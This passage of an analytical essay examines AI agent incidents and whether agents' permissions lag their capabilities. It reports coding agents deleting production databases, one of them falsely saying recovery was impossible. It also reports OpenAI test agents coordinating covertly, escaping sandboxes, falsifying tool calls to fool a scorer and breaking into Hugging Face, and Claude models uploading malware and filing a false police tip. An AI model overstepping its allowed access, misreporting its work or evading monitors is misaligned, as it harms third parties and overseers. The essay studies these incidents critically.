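The agent then falsely told Lemkin that it could not restore the data. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered it himself, and he told the magazine that he now knew to challenge such claims. The Stack noted that Replit's introductory documentation described a rollback feature that also reversed database changes. SaaStr replies, in effect, that the agent had no access to that documentation.

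A separate development database would have prevented the loss. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion "should never be possible", and within 72 hours announced separate databases, easier restoration and a planning-only mode for the agent. Replit now states in its documentation that the agent can't modify the live database and reads it through a read-only copy. Users who remove a live database have seven days to ask for it back.

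The agent can still affect live data indirectly. If it removes a column from the development database, publishing the app also removes it from the live database. Replit flags changes that could delete data and asks the user to approve them, but this helps only if the user doesn't approve everything out of habit.

### PocketOS and the token in an unrelated file

Jer Crane founded PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, he described how the company lost its live database on a Friday afternoon. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry gives the date as April 24, 2026.

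The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found mismatched login credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. To do so, it searched for an access token, which works like a password, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed the agent to delete storage. A single request, which took nine seconds, deleted the live database and the backups that Railway kept in the same volume.

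The latest backup Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday, PocketOS's customers had no record of the people arriving to collect rental cars. Crane spent the day helping the customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that on Sunday, Railway restored the missing data within 30 minutes of its chief executive, Jake Cooper, contacting Crane. Railway had kept separate off-site backups, and PocketOS apparently lost no data permanently.

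Crane blamed Cursor and Railway. Cursor advertised protection against destructive actions, and PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, but the agent broke them. Crane concluded that such rules are "advisory, not enforcing". Cooper described the agent as a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token, a description that puts more of the responsibility on PocketOS.

They also disagreed about whether PocketOS could have limited the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token had complete authority. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but concedes that the company did not make it obvious which one to choose. Those tokens are limited to particular projects or environments, and Abdelwahab lists none that can only manage domains. If PocketOS needed to manage its live service's domains,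 even a narrower token might have been able to delete the live database, so Crane's complaint has some merit.

An undo period would have helped no matter which token Crane had chosen. People who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the programming interface, which agents tend to use, took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to both. Crane also wants a confirmation step outside the agent's reach, such as a text message to the owner, because an agent could complete an ordinary confirmation itself.

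When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Crane called this a confession. The explanation is plausible, but an agent's explanation is generated text, not a record of how it made a decision. Replit's agent had been wrong about something much easier to check.

Railway made most of the known changes after the incident. Crane told Leib, "I thought we were protected", but still planned to use AI every day.

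### Amazon's dispute over Kiro

In February 2026, the *Financial Times* reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that one of Amazon's own coding agents, Kiro, had contributed to an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers let Kiro make certain changes to a customer-facing system in mid-December 2025. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was interrupted for 13 hours. AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers operating them, and the engineers did not need the second person's approval that was normally required.

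Amazon published a rebuttal saying the cause was "user error", specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted Amazon about it. The company called the event brief but didn't give its length. It neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had chosen to delete the environment.

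The newspaper also reported a second outage involving AI tools. Amazon called this "entirely false", but a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event did happen, in another part of Amazon.

Amazon's explanation contradicts the report less than its tone suggests. An agent has excess permission if it inherits broader access than its engineer was meant to have. Amazon is right that the role would have let a person delete the environment too, but the sources don't describe the task in enough detail to show whether a person would have done so. Amazon also sells Kiro to other companies, so it has a reason to prefer an explanation that leaves the agent out.

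By default, Kiro asks for authorization before it acts, so someone had either changed that setting or approved the deletion. Amazon now requires a second person to review access to live systems and has added other safeguards and staff training. These measures don't show who or what was at fault. The Decoder thinks they are hard to reconcile with the claim of user error, but a second reviewer is also a sensible protection against user error.

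### Agent, access and recovery

| Incident | What the agent did wrong | Access beyond the task | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Deleted a database during a freeze | Development work reached live customer data | Rollback worked, but the agent denied it |
| PocketOS | Deleted a volume without checking what it held | A token for web domains could delete storage | Off-site backups existed, but PocketOS got them only on Sunday |
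| Amazon | Reportedly deleted a live environment | The engineer's role was broader than expected | Service reportedly took 13 hours to return |

A perfectly reliable agent would have prevented all three incidents, but none is available. Deployers and hosting companies can already narrow agents' access, which would have prevented at least the first and third incidents even if the agents had made the same mistakes.

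The harm a deletion does depends on how well the data can be recovered. Replit and Railway both had usable copies of the data. Much of the harm came from customers not knowing this, which they would have learned from a practice restoration beforehand. Other deployers have been less lucky. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes a later case in which an agent with access to a production server erased months of work, leaving the show unable to air.

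Restricting an agent's access doesn't prevent damage when a person acts on its bad advice. In March 2026, after several outages on its shopping website and app, Amazon said that only one had involved AI tools. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The tool itself needed no access to the live system. The extent of AI's role is again in dispute. Internal documents seen by CNBC and the *Financial Times* originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but someone removed the reference before the meeting to discuss the incidents.

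Nobody knows how common such incidents are. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* by Cyera, which sells security products for AI, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. We can't calculate a failure rate from this count without knowing how many tasks agents performed.

### Why success leads to wider access

Deployers have little reason to give an agent access to anything important if it often fails, but they are more tempted to if it nearly always succeeds. Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, let Claude Code make and carry out changes to a website from start to finish. A setup mistake on a new laptop left the agent unable to tell the live system from duplicates that it could safely delete, and it deleted the live one, including a database with years of course data. According to Nolan (2026) in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, Grigorev recovered the data with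 help from AWS and wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent". An Amazon engineer told Nolan that people were coming to rely on AI so much that they stopped reviewing its code altogether.

The three main incidents are weaker evidence for this explanation, because the deployers did not widen access step by step as their trust grew. Replit's agent had access to the live database from the beginning, Crane gave the token its authority without realizing it, and Amazon's engineer had a broader role than expected. Past success may have made the deployers less likely to check what access the agent already had. Crane stressed that PocketOS was using the most capable and expensive model available, as if that alone should have been protection.

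Rare failures are also hard for any one deployer to see. Suppose an agent makes a destructive mistake once in 10,000 tasks. A developer who gives it 20 tasks a day will see one about every 500 working days, or two years, while 100,000 such developers will see about 200 a day in total. Most of them can truthfully report that the agent has never harmed anything, but even a long clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

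A better agent can therefore do more damage than a worse one. If an agent makes a mistake on one task in 100, and a reviewer catches each mistake at a cost of $10, mistakes cost an average of 10 cents per task. Suppose its successor makes one mistake in 1,000 tasks, so the deployer stops reviewing its work and connects it to the live system, where a mistake costs $10,000. The average cost rises to $10 per task, a hundred times as much, even though the agent makes a tenth as many mistakes.

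Replit's agent got unexpectedly empty query results, PocketOS's agent hit a credential mismatch, and Grigorev's agent encountered an incomplete laptop setup. Each agent took a destructive way around the problem. Hundreds of routine successes are weak evidence of how an agent will handle unusual problems like these. SaaStr recommends that agents start with minimal permissions and get more as they prove reliable, which is sensible as long as the trial includes things going wrong.

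### Whether reliability has kept pace

Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' accuracy had improved much faster than their overall reliability. They gave each agent 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks, and ran each task five times under the same conditions. They also reworded the instructions in five ways, changed the format of the agent's tools, and deliberately made tools or logins fail with a probability of 20%. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was. They combined the results into 12 measures.

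Agents coped well with failing tools but were often sensitive to harmless changes in wording. Many could solve a task on one attempt but not on the next. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Paying for the most capable model, as PocketOS did, therefore doesn't guarantee consistent behavior.

The results on confidence were mixed. Recent models are better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence is closer to their actual success rate. But an agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and its reports don't help identify the 20% that fail. To be useful for that, an agent has to report lower confidence on the tasks it gets wrong. Models generally got better at this on the customer service tasks but not on the assistant tasks, where some of the newest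 models did worse than earlier ones, so a deployer can't yet count on an agent to stop and ask at the right moment.

Rabanser and colleagues calculated robustness to failing tools by comparing success rates with and without the failures, so a high score doesn't show that an agent responds to failures safely. An agent that gets past a rejected login by finding someone else's token would count as robust if it finished the task, though their safety measures might record the same behavior as a violation.

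Safety, the part of the study most relevant to the deleted databases, improved. The newest models broke the rules of the customer service tasks much less often, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. The most common were wrong charges and refunds. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the "overall reliability" average because they were concerned that good average behavior would hide rare disasters, so the slow growth in that average does not reflect the improvement in safety.

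Their separate safety score has a similar weakness. It is 1 minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity, where a low-severity violation counts as 0.25 and a high-severity one as 1. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks and one that commits a high-severity violation in 1% both score 0.99, though a company with one live database would much rather have the first.

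The study has too few tasks to measure very rare failures, and its newest models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors. It is therefore weak evidence about how often a current agent would delete a database. Rabanser and colleagues recommend that organizations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before they move an agent from an isolated trial to live systems. This would not have protected Lemkin, because he thought the agent was still working on a test database.

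## Agents that went beyond their permissions at OpenAI and Anthropic

The agents that deleted databases used access that their deployers had knowingly or unknowingly given them. In 2026, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got into systems that nobody had meant them to touch. The overhang argument leaves this case out because it depends on deployers loosening their limits. An agent that gets around a limit can use its capability even if the deployer's rules stay the same.

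### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could hack. In each task, an agent must break into software through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. Tens of thousands of agents worked on these tasks in separate sandboxes. OpenAI intended them to have no contact with the internet or each other, but hundreds attacked Hugging Face.

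METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the most detailed account of what the agents did. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI. They studied about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent each other. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran an unreleased research model, and the rest ran the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

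ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be exploited through the specified weakness. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. On July 8, one of them discovered that it could leave messages in a software package store that all the agents shared, and used it to ask for help. About 1,200 agents eventually communicated this way.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how the benchmark generates its flags, so any of them could have submitted a correct answer. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would also check their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag improperly. The agents spent days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI's version did not have, and that effort led to the attack on Hugging Face.

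On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next day, agents broke into Hugging Face's servers through previously unknown flaws, and about 700 joined the attack. METR had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model classified about 60 as mainly trying to understand or access the scorer, and about 30 as mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' transcripts. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

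Many agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another justified continuing with "task impossible, peers doing it". A few refused to take part. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset, another, which had itself found the Hugging Face credentials, vetoed the plan as social engineering (manipulating a person to get access). METR's scan found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did so.

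### Damage and missed warnings

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and gained credentials for the company's messaging platform. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and locked the agents out on July 13. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that OpenAI still didn't know its own agents were responsible. Over the next six days, agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. A security alert on July 19 led OpenAI to the cause, and OpenAI disclosed its role two days later.

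OpenAI had earlier chances to stop this. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. In early July, heavy agent activity crashed the package store. OpenAI's security team fixed a known vulnerability and rebuilt the store, which erased the messages. The leaders of that response did not know about the message board, and the evaluations resumed. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring system it had by late August would have alerted its staff more than a day before the break-in, but no such monitoring covered these evaluations in July.

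OpenAI locked away the research model, extended its monitoring, and paused training on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

METR's investigation was useful but limited. OpenAI chose the dates and could redact any non-public information, although METR reports that it redacted nothing else important to the conclusions. The seven agreed questions did not include whether the behavior was part of a wider pattern. Because the transcripts were so long, the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, and it sometimes described malicious behavior too charitably. Commenters on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, objected that this model had taken part in the attack. OpenAI's account confirms the break-in and the message board, so these limits mostly affect the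 findings about motives and concealment.

### Claude on the open internet

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems in three cybersecurity evaluations. In September, it disclosed a fourth case, which had occurred in January. The same outside company had built all four evaluations. Claude had been told in its prompts that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

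In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and Claude used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security vendor's database. In its reasoning, Claude repeatedly described the environment as a simulation. Anthropic reran the model from various points in the transcript with stronger evidence that the environment was real, and the model stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous.

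Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company. It assumed the company was part of the exercise because it could reach the company's systems from the exercise network and the company had the same name as the fictional target. None of the prompts stated which systems were in scope. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

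### The October report and the Philadelphia tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, described milder behavior. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and evaded limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House, and judged the real-world impact minimal.

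These cases matter because they happened during ordinary work. *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, says that the detailed examples came from tasks such as web searches, scientific analysis and data collection, not hacking exercises. Anthropic calls most of the behavior "persistence", meaning that when Claude could not complete a task as given, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

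In the best-known case, an Anthropic model submitted a false tip about a murder. On July 18, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was a Philadelphia police site for unsolved murders, where Claude filled out a form saying it might have information about a case. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the site's records showed the tip marked as spam, and it never reached the police.

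Anthropic notified the police on October 7, 81 days after the tip. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", The Business Times reported. They also noted that unsolved cases involve grieving families, and said technology companies must stop their systems from giving false information to law enforcement. Anthropic's safeguards did not stop the tip, and it did little harm only because the website treated it as spam.

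This mistake was easy to make because filling out a form is an obvious choice for an agent that has to invent something to do on a page with one. Anthropic thinks it might have avoided some of the failures by stating the targets, permitted actions and network limits more clearly, but adds that users give agents ambiguous tasks every day. It turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it had checked its security and monitoring. It also changed its training to make such behavior less likely.

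### Permission on paper and actual reach

An agent's reach is everything it can affect in practice, whether through credentials, an open connection or a flaw it can exploit. Restrictions on what an agent is permitted to do, such as Lemkin's code freeze at Replit, limit its reach only if something enforces them.

| Agent | What the task allowed | What the agent reached |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test agents | Attacking one program each through a specified weakness | Each other, the internet, Hugging Face and an OpenAI cluster |
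| Claude Mythos 5 | An exercise without internet access | PyPI and a security vendor's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | An exercise against a fictional company | A real company with the same name |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Example tasks on random web pages | A police tip form |

From the start, the three Claude models could reach more than Anthropic intended, because of a misconfiguration or a loosely defined task. Open Magazine's *CLAUDE FOUND THE INTERNET* describes the resulting danger: "an agent can mistake ability for permission". This closely fits Opus 4.7, but not the many agents at OpenAI that recognized they had no permission and continued.

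OpenAI's agents also gained access they had not been given. An administrator can find an open connection by checking the settings, but can't find an unknown security flaw that way. A sandbox that contained one model may fail to contain another that is better at hacking, even if the sandbox hasn't changed. Hacking is therefore hard to restrict through permissions alone, because an agent can use the same skill to get around them.

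This weakens premise 2 of the overhang argument, that agents are limited mainly by permission. It also weakens the case for using limits on permission as a safety margin. ExxonMobil can keep a capable agent in an advisory role, but if the agent can still reach the systems it advises on, the safety margin depends on the agent obeying its instructions.

The Hugging Face attack is not a clear case of either excess permission or unused capability. OpenAI had not given the agents permission to attack anyone, so they did not have excess permission in the usual sense. The agents were skilled enough to break into a company's servers, but their behavior did not show reliable capability, because they broke in to fool a check that did not exist.

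### Why usage figures miss it

An approval rate covers only the requests an agent makes. An agent that gets around a limit makes no request, so an attack would not change the rate. In the Claude runs that Anthropic analyzed in depth, no human took part after the first instruction, so there were no requests to approve.

Running time isn't a reliable way to detect these incidents either. The four incidents at Anthropic comprised seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. OpenAI did find that the agents driving its incident used an exceptionally large amount of reasoning effort. Long runs give an agent more opportunity to go wrong, but an agent could spend 20 hours breaking into a company or 20 hours honestly failing at an impossible task.

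Such incidents are also too rare to affect typical figures. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access, led it to six of the seven runs, or about one in 23,500. Even the 99.9th-percentile turn length in its February study would not reflect events that rare. The incidents also all happened inside evaluations, while that study covered customers' use.

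Even a record of an agent's actions can mislead. METR found that at least 96 of its transcripts, about 7%, contained falsified tool calls, in which the agent appeared to run one command but ran another. The falsifications METR found were small, obvious tests. The agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer rather than people, but a person reading the transcript would also have seen the wrong command.

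### A warning or a failure of containment

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and expects many other companies' models, including open-source ones, to have similar abilities soon. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, by one of the investigators, describes large teams of agents working on ambitious ways to cheat. The investigator had assumed that reports of agents leaving notes for each other were garbled.

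Others emphasize how unusual the tests were. In ExploitGym, agents had instructions to hack, and many had tasks that they could not complete legitimately. OpenAI had never seen a correct answer to 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. One LessWrong commenter argued that researchers should retire the benchmark. OpenAI had also left out the safeguards it uses in its products. When it later tested a model with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions, the tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* similarly attributes Anthropic's incidents to the misconfiguration, not to "a model deciding to break out".

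Anthropic initially leaned toward this view and called its July cases closer to operational failures. It changed its mind in September, after finding that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had been willing to risk harm to finish a task. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, though always after stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic still considers such attacks unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to hack anything.

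The unusual tests probably explain why the worst incidents were so severe, but they don't explain the October cases, in which Claude worked around restrictions during everyday tasks. Product safeguards help a great deal, but rare failures such as deleted databases still add up when a company runs enough agents. Agents may also influence one another. At OpenAI, one agent's request for help started a message board that drew in about 1,200 agents.

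### Lawsuits and investigations

Two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23 and cited the Hugging Face incident as an example. The bill would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models if the government orders it. But its reporting requirement covers only events outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. OpenAI's evaluation was a structured test, so the bill might not have required the company to report the incident.

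California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The May warnings that OpenAI overlooked are likely to matter to that claim. On December 4, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. The Commission had already asked the companies how they test and contain their models. Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act exempts such testing as research. If they are right, the Commission could regulate models on the market but not the internal tests in which these agents attacked other companies.

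## How fast the gap closes and what closes it

OpenAI's agents took three days to get from a shared message board to Hugging Face's servers. Anthropic took about six months to make automatic approval the default on every Claude Code plan. ExxonMobil's data agent still needed a supervisor's approval when the company described it in July 2026. These differences are relevant to two premises of the overhang argument. Premise 2 is that the limit is mainly permission and can change quickly. Premise 3 is that better tooling, growing trust or competition will change it.

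| Case | What changed | Who decided | How long it took | Whom it affected | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's default | Software took over from approval prompts | Anthropic | 143 days from preview to default for subscribers, 188 for all plans | Users who had never chosen a setting | Partial, for unattended runs |
| Claude Code users' habits | Full automatic approval rose from about 20% to over 40% of sessions | Each user | Hundreds of sessions | Heavy users | None known |
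| Claude Mythos and Fable | The public got a version with safeguards | Anthropic | 63 days | About 50 organizations at first, then everyone | 19 days offline after a US government order |
| Dots | A $20 plan included the agent | OpenAI | 64 days | Plus subscribers | None |
| ExxonMobil's data agent | Nothing | ExxonMobil | – | – | – |
| EU oversight duty | Lawmakers postponed it | The EU | About eight months | Developers of high-risk systems | The duty now starts in 2027 and 2028 |
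| Deletions at SaaStr, PocketOS and Amazon | Agents used access they already had | Nobody deliberately | No delay | The companies and some customers | Replit, Railway and Amazon added safeguards |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Agents got out of their sandboxes | The agents | Three days | Hugging Face | Hugging Face locked them out two days later |

The times have different starting points. Claude Code's time runs from when Anthropic first offered automatic approval, and Mythos's from when Anthropic announced that it was withholding the model. Few figures show how many people were affected. Anthropic's announcement of the new default doesn't include one, and the clearest count for any recent agent is Meta's 10 million Muse accounts in a month and a half. The cases also overrepresent fast changes, because a company that leaves its agents' settings alone rarely makes the news.

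### Four routes

Of the deliberate routes, a vendor's change to a default setting closed the gap fastest. Claude Code subscribers got one week's notice that auto mode would become the default, although Anthropic had spent much longer preparing. Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code, wrote in August that the team had used only auto mode for many months, according to Сизов (2026), *Anthropic вмикає автоматичний режим Клода Кода за замовчуванням*, a Ukrainian news report. The people who built the automatic check had slowly come to trust it, and the new default applied it to customers without that experience. Anthropic also removed a small cost on the day it announced the default, when it stopped charging subscribers for the extra tokens each check uses.

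As users come to trust an agent, each of them individually gives it more permission. They may still withhold permission for some work, as Gusto's Chad Kunsman does when he turns auto mode off for live infrastructure. Approval rates are hard to interpret as a measure of trust because fatigue can raise them as much as trust does.

Competition gives a company a reason to use one of the other routes sooner. It probably brought forward the public release of Fable 5 and the cheaper version of Dots, and it may have influenced Claude Code's default. By July, OpenAI's rival coding agent, Codex, had a similar mode called Auto-review, and Anthropic hired a testing company, Trajectory Labs, to compare the two. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, using prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude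 models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Auto-review. OpenAI updated Auto-review before Anthropic published the result, so the figure may already have been out of date. Still, Anthropic was using safety to sell automatic approval, which suggests that competition can both speed up a release and improve its safeguards.

An agent can close the gap by its own action, without any decision by a deployer. On the other three routes, a person or company can wait, set conditions or change its mind. The clearest example of an agent acting on its own is the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI discovered eight days after its agents broke in. PocketOS is a borderline case, because the agent searched for and used a token that Jer Crane had created for another purpose.

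### Two meanings of "sudden"

Anthropic's February study found no sudden closing of the gap in typical use, in the sense of agents quickly starting to do much more work alone. It reported that nearly every percentile of turn length below the 99th was stable and that the longest turns grew smoothly.

A release can also be sudden because it reaches many people at once. By June, about half of active command-line users had written their own exceptions to the approval prompts. At the rate that share was growing, the other half would have taken about a year to do the same. The new default applied to every subscriber who had never chosen a setting, beginning with the first session they started after August 14.

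The second kind of change can happen without the first. Users already approved nearly all requests, so most of the actions that automatic approval allowed in August would also have gone ahead in July. Some users' agents lost freedom. At Gusto, where engineers had been drifting toward skipping the checks entirely, the automatic check blocked something in about 10% of sessions. But the checking moved overnight from individual users, some of whom were careful, to one piece of software. A flaw in that software could let the same bad command through for everyone.

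A smooth curve of average use therefore doesn't rule out a sudden release, because the curve would barely show a new default until people began giving their agents different work.

### Limits that change quickly and limits that don't

Settings can change in a day, and access to a finished model can change in weeks. Law and liability take much longer to change. The EU took about eight months just to postpone its oversight duty, and the delay gave hospital agents no new permissions. Reorganizing work, such as how a hospital orders wheelchairs, may take the longest.

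An agent can take over a job only after every limit on it is gone, so the timing depends on the limit that takes longest to remove. But an agent needs only one unblocked path to get around its limits. This explains why the attack on Hugging Face took days while hospital agents have been held back for years, even though the attack was technically far harder than most of the work those agents do.

Premise 2 holds best for individual programmers and small companies, because a setting is often their only limit. It fails for hospitals. Claude Code falls in between, because its permissions changed quickly but output rose only modestly.

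Tooling has the strongest support of the three causes in premise 3, since companies that had refused to skip the checks accepted auto mode. Trust closes the gap slowly, and competition seems to have affected when permission changed more than whether it did. The premise is incomplete because it leaves out agents that act on their own. ExxonMobil's agent is a possible counterexample to the claim that permission *will* change, but a few months is too short to tell.

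Permission can also shrink quickly. Replit announced tighter limits within 72 hours of the deletion at SaaStr, and Amazon and Anthropic also restricted access after incidents. Most of these changes fixed only the specific weakness that had allowed the damage and otherwise left the agents as autonomous as before. OpenAI went further by locking away its research model and pausing training, although its customers' agents kept their permissions.

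### Heninger's search for earlier overhangs

If technologies tend to advance quickly after being held back, history should contain examples. In 2023, Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts looked for some. He wanted to know what would follow a pause in AI development, so he counted only cases where something outside the technology, such as a law or a war, halted its progress while an important input kept improving, as engines might improve during a ban on faster cars. After the halt, the better input also had to produce unusually fast growth until the technology caught up with its old trend.

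Heninger examined several hundred graphs from 21 AI Impacts case studies of sudden technological progress and from the Performance Curve Database, whose 135 entries mostly track cost and production. He looked for graphs that showed a steady trend, then a pause, then a rapid recovery, and investigated what had caused the pattern. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later fully legalized.

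The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work. Meanwhile, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft, and these engines became widely available to private buyers after 1958. Progress did not properly resume until 1963, when a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time. The record then rose very rapidly for two years, but stalled again just short of its old trend. Heninger also doubted that it was a useful precedent, because record attempts attracted little money. If fast cars had mattered more, someone might have fitted a jet engine earlier.

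The graph for optical cables looked even more like an overhang, but the pause came from the technology itself. Engineers had to make three changes at once to get from the third generation of cables to the fourth, whereas most earlier steps had needed one. Particle accelerators also improved in bursts, as each new design replaced one that had reached its limits. Heninger also considered alcohol in the United States, because industry improved greatly during Prohibition, from 1920 to 1933. He found no usable data on production costs, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

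His one-word summary of the answer was "No." He still thought a hardware overhang was plausible enough to worry about, but not the most likely result of a pause. He suggested three reasons why catch-up growth is rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. For example, when scientists ended their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments, they replaced it with strict guidelines. A ban also drives investors and talented people into other fields. And if the banned technology was a major source of demand for the input, the input improves more slowly too.

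Readers objected in the comments. One proposed the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s, which limited battleships while aircraft kept improving. By that reader's count, which gave small carriers less weight, the American carrier fleet then grew about eightfold during the Second World War. Heninger checked and found something like an overhang for the US Navy but not for most other great powers, though he came to consider the data unreliable. A naval historian added that the United States built so many carriers because it was at war. Another reader thought nuclear power was an example, since engineers have designed several generations of better reactors that hardly anyone has built. But that reader expected growth to be slow at first if governments relaxed the rules, because the industry would have to rebuild its workforce and factories.

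The most damaging objection was that pauses imposed from outside are very rare. If few technologies have met this first part of Heninger's definition, finding no overhang in hundreds of graphs is weak evidence about what happens after such a pause.

His result is even weaker evidence about permission, because he studied halts in development, while approval prompts restrict the use of a released product that its developers keep improving. None of his three reasons applies to restrictions that a vendor sets. Anthropic could lift the restriction without a political fight, approval prompts did not drive investors or engineers out of AI, and models improved rapidly while users were still clicking through the prompts. His first reason does apply to legal limits on agents in medicine, which are more likely to loosen one task at a time than to disappear.

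Prohibition (1920–1933) is more like a limit on agents' permissions than a pause in AI development, because it restricted the use of a finished product. When it ended, drinking did not surge above its old level. But many Americans had kept drinking illegally, much as many Claude Code users had already stopped checking its actions, so there was less pent-up demand. The comparison also leaves out growth in capability, since agents can become many times more capable while their permissions stay restricted.

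### The case for slow diffusion

In April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish the invention of better AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption and diffusion, in which people and organizations start using those products and adapt to them. Benchmark scores can improve quickly while the later stages remain slow. Even if a company releases a product to everyone on the same day, adoption takes time because people still have to change their habits and learn what can go wrong.

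The main historical example is the electric motor. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric one. The large gains came when they redesigned whole factories around production lines, which also meant hiring, training and managing workers differently. Similarly, a company may gain little from giving an agent one step of an old process.

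The argument doesn't depend on AI progress being slow. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote that readers who had come to agree with them because GPT-5 was disappointing might have misunderstood their view. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan listed learning curves and safety as the limits on early adoption, and organizational change, laws and norms as the limits on the adaptation that follows. On this account, Claude Code had to overcome the first two limits, while hospitals face all five.

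Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, applied the same view to much stronger models. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think human and organizational change will limit the pace of transformation more than capabilities do. If AI discovers drugs faster, for instance, patients still have to wait for clinical trials. They think slowing change can provide valuable time, but they criticize resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers and ask whether drug testing could be faster. They would therefore count some unused capability as a loss. They also doubt that all of the supposed unused capability exists, because in one of their projects expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers that leading agents had produced.

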